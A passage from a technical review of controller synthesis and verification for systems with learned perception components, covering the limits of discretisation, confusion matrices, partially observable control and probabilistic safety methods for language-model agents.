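Only synthesis and verification connect the response to the probability of completing the leg safely. Engineers can also combine approaches, for example by adding a shield to a synthesised controller and verifying the result. The probabilities in the model must then account for the actions the shield blocks.

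### Where synthesis is weak

DeepDECS needs a classifier with a small number of classes, but many networks produce richer outputs, such as a distance or the outlines of all the objects in a picture. Engineers can convert these outputs into classes, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did, but the conversion loses information. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centreline into bands, with one boundary at 1.6 metres. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres away and TaxiNet estimates 1.7, the estimate counts as an error, although 20 centimetres hardly matters. An estimate that is wrong by 3 metres may still fall in the same band as the true position and count as correct. A contract that limits the size of the error would describe this network better.

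The number of classes is also a problem. TaxiNet's five positions and three headings make 15 combined classes, so a full confusion matrix has 225 entries, and two runtime checks would raise this to 900. The 11,108 images would then provide an average of about 12 examples per entry, and many entries would be empty. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided this by assuming that errors in position and heading are independent. The number of deterministic controllers would grow even faster, from 14 million to about 200 trillion with a single check.

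Continuous motion causes similar difficulties. The usual solution, described by Yin and colleagues, is to divide the continuous states into a finite number of regions, synthesise a controller for these, and translate that controller back to the original system. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Scarbro and Mangal divided four quantities into three ranges each, which gave 81 regions and one failure state. Ten ranges each would give 10,000 regions. Their guarantee covers only the finite model, so a designer would need a separate bound on the difference between it and the real cart.

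Controllers that remember earlier reports are harder to synthesise because the best response generally depends on the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far, and these probabilities vary continuously. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) therefore uses a tree search that explores only the probabilities reachable from the starting point and concentrates on promising actions. The paper demonstrates the search on a simulated drone looking for a target with an imprecise sensor. Running the search for longer brings the result closer to the best controller, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

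For some tasks, nobody can list the states in advance. For example, an agent based on a language model may write any message or run any command, so it has no natural finite set of states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, found only one study on probabilistic safety among the studies it covered. That study, *ProbGuard* (2025), learns a Markov chain from recordings of the agent's behaviour and uses it to predict violations. The survey found none that used a tool like PRISM to check an agent's plans against PCTL requirements. A chain learned from recordings also gives little information about situations that are not in them.

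In other cases the states are simple, but the engineers do not know the machine until it is running, or the machine changes over time. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) synthesise a controller from the requirements and a few example machines. Each of the controller's actions has a condition. For instance, a controller that distributes tasks between two processors may choose the first only if it is not busy. Before the controller is used on a new machine, a program checks which conditions that machine meets. The method's requirements are absolute, such as "never overload a processor", so it cannot yet use a classifier's error rates.
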